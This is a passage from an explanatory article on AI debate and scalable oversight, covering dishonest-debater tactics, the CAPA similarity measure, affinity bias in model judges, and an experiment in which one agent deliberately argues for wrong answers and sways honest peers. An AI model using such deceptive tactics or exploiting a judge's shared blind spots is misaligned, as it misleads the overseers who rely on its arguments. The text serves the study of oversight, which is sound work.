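4. They continue with that smaller claim until the judge can settle what remains.

Suppose Bob gives each of Alice's hundred steps a 99% probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice can't find it either, so she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong.

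The same tactic can defeat an honest argument. If all hundred steps are true, Bob can give each 99%, and Alice gains little by showing that one estimate is one percentage point too low. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer might use many overlapping tests to support the claim that some code works, so that doubt about one test hardly matters.

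Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument whose parts it can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even when the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover cannot find a stable argument for it. The July 2026 version corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability caused in the main theorem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is a theoretical study of how much human judgement debate requires.

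The theory of debate does not require the debaters to have learned different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the honest estimator in their proof by having the prover play repeatedly against itself. The theory limits how much more computing power one debater can need than the other, whereas the case for a team of models trained on different data depends on what each model knows.

### Where training data matters to oversight

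Copies of the same model can debate each other, but they may share the same errors. In many experiments, the researchers assign one debater the right answer, so somebody always argues for it. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which answer is right. If the debaters choose for themselves and both have learned the same wrong date for a treaty, both will give that date and the judge will hear no case against it. A debater trained on different sources might give another date. The judge's training matters too, because a judge that has learned the same wrong date is likely to accept it.

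Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when judges and the models they assess are alike. Their similarity score, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same ability would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement takes account of the probability that each model gives to every option. If the models give the right option average probabilities of *a* and *b*, and each question has *m* options, expected agreement is

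*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*m* − 1)

For two models that are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they agree on 64% of the questions, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and a negative score means less. The formula assumes that independent mistakes would spread evenly over the wrong options, so it doesn't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

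In the study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges approved more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and approval. More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant. One large Qwen judge approved 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

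Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it with recruiters favouring applicants like themselves. Much of it could have a simpler explanation, which is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs and so approves wrong answers it would have given itself. This would be equally worrying for oversight, because the judge would still miss mistakes it shares with the model it is checking.

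A second experiment supports the use of supervisors with different knowledge. Small models labelled training examples for larger ones, in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the small models averaged only 79.2%. Larger models gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation between similarity and gain of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The larger models also learned some things from their supervisors that training on correct answers did not teach them. On questions that the supervisor got right but a larger model trained on correct answers got wrong, larger models trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42.2% of the time.

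Suitable supervisors may become harder to find. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher CAPA scores with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. This agrees with the studies of shared errors between model families, but Goel and colleagues did not vary the training data either. They note that their results are correlations, and they leave debate to future work. Elasky and colleagues always used debaters and a judge from the same developer, so a judge from another developer might have caught more mistakes.

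In theoretical work discussed by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that dishonest debaters can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors and that diverse juries might prevent this. When Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method significantly improved panels of models, even with more judges.

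In their panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority accepted the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. This is encouraging for the proposal to mix models, although question difficulty may explain part of these results, as in the transcript studies.

### A dishonest agent in a cooperative discussion

Standard deliberation assumes that every agent is trying to find the right answer. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of three agents deliberately argues for a wrong answer. The two honest agents were initially copies of the same model. The researchers then replaced one of them with an honest agent from another model family.

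The table covers questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at the start. It shows how often at least one of them had a wrong answer by the end.

| Original model and task | All three agents honest copies | One copy dishonest | One copy dishonest, one honest copy replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
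| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement helped in all three settings. But the new agent was one of the two honest agents being counted, so it could lower the figure by keeping its own correct answers, without helping its partner. On mathematics, the mixed team with a dishonest member lost fewer correct answers than three honest copies did. The team of honest copies had one more agent that could lose correct answers, but the new model may also have been better at mathematics. Showing that a different model family protects the team would require a replacement of equal ability.

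An agent from another family can also do harm. In a separate test on mathematics, two Llama agents worked with a third agent from another family, which was either honest or dishonest. By the end of the debate, the honest agents were right 71% of the time when the third agent was honest and 22% when it was dishonest, compared with 42% in a team of three honest Llama agents. Different training makes an honest agent's influence more valuable, but it doesn't enable the other agents to tell whether that agent is honest.

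### Testing answers and finding new ones

Agreement among cooperating agents is weak evidence that their answer is honest, because agents often conform to the majority and nobody in the discussion gains by exposing a false claim. If all the agents had learned to give the same misleading answer, they would agree immediately. Agents trained differently are less likely to share exactly the same fault, which is a good reason to use them as critics. But critics also need an incentive to object, which the rules of oversight debate provide.

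Those rules do little to widen the range of solutions. A contest between two fixed answers can't return a third, even when both are poor. A judge could decide which of two housing policies has the better case when neither debater has considered the best policy. Training might narrow the range further if debaters learn to offer whatever answer their judge accepts most easily. None of these experiments measured solution diversity, so this effect is untested.

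Internal review by a separate model lies between deliberation and debate. One or more models write drafts, and another looks for faults before the user sees an answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure of this kind, with one answer, one critique and a verdict. It takes less computation than a long debate and doesn't require the writers to adopt one another's ideas. To preserve variety, a designer could have several differently trained models write independently, then give each draft to a reviewer trained differently from its writer.

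A reviewer only has to notice what is wrong with an answer, not be able to write a better one. However, Elasky and colleagues point out that critics in earlier studies sometimes invented faults. A reviewer could also reject a sound but unusual solution because the reviewer's training data contained nothing like it, so a test of internal review would have to count the good drafts that reviewers reject as well as the bad ones they catch.
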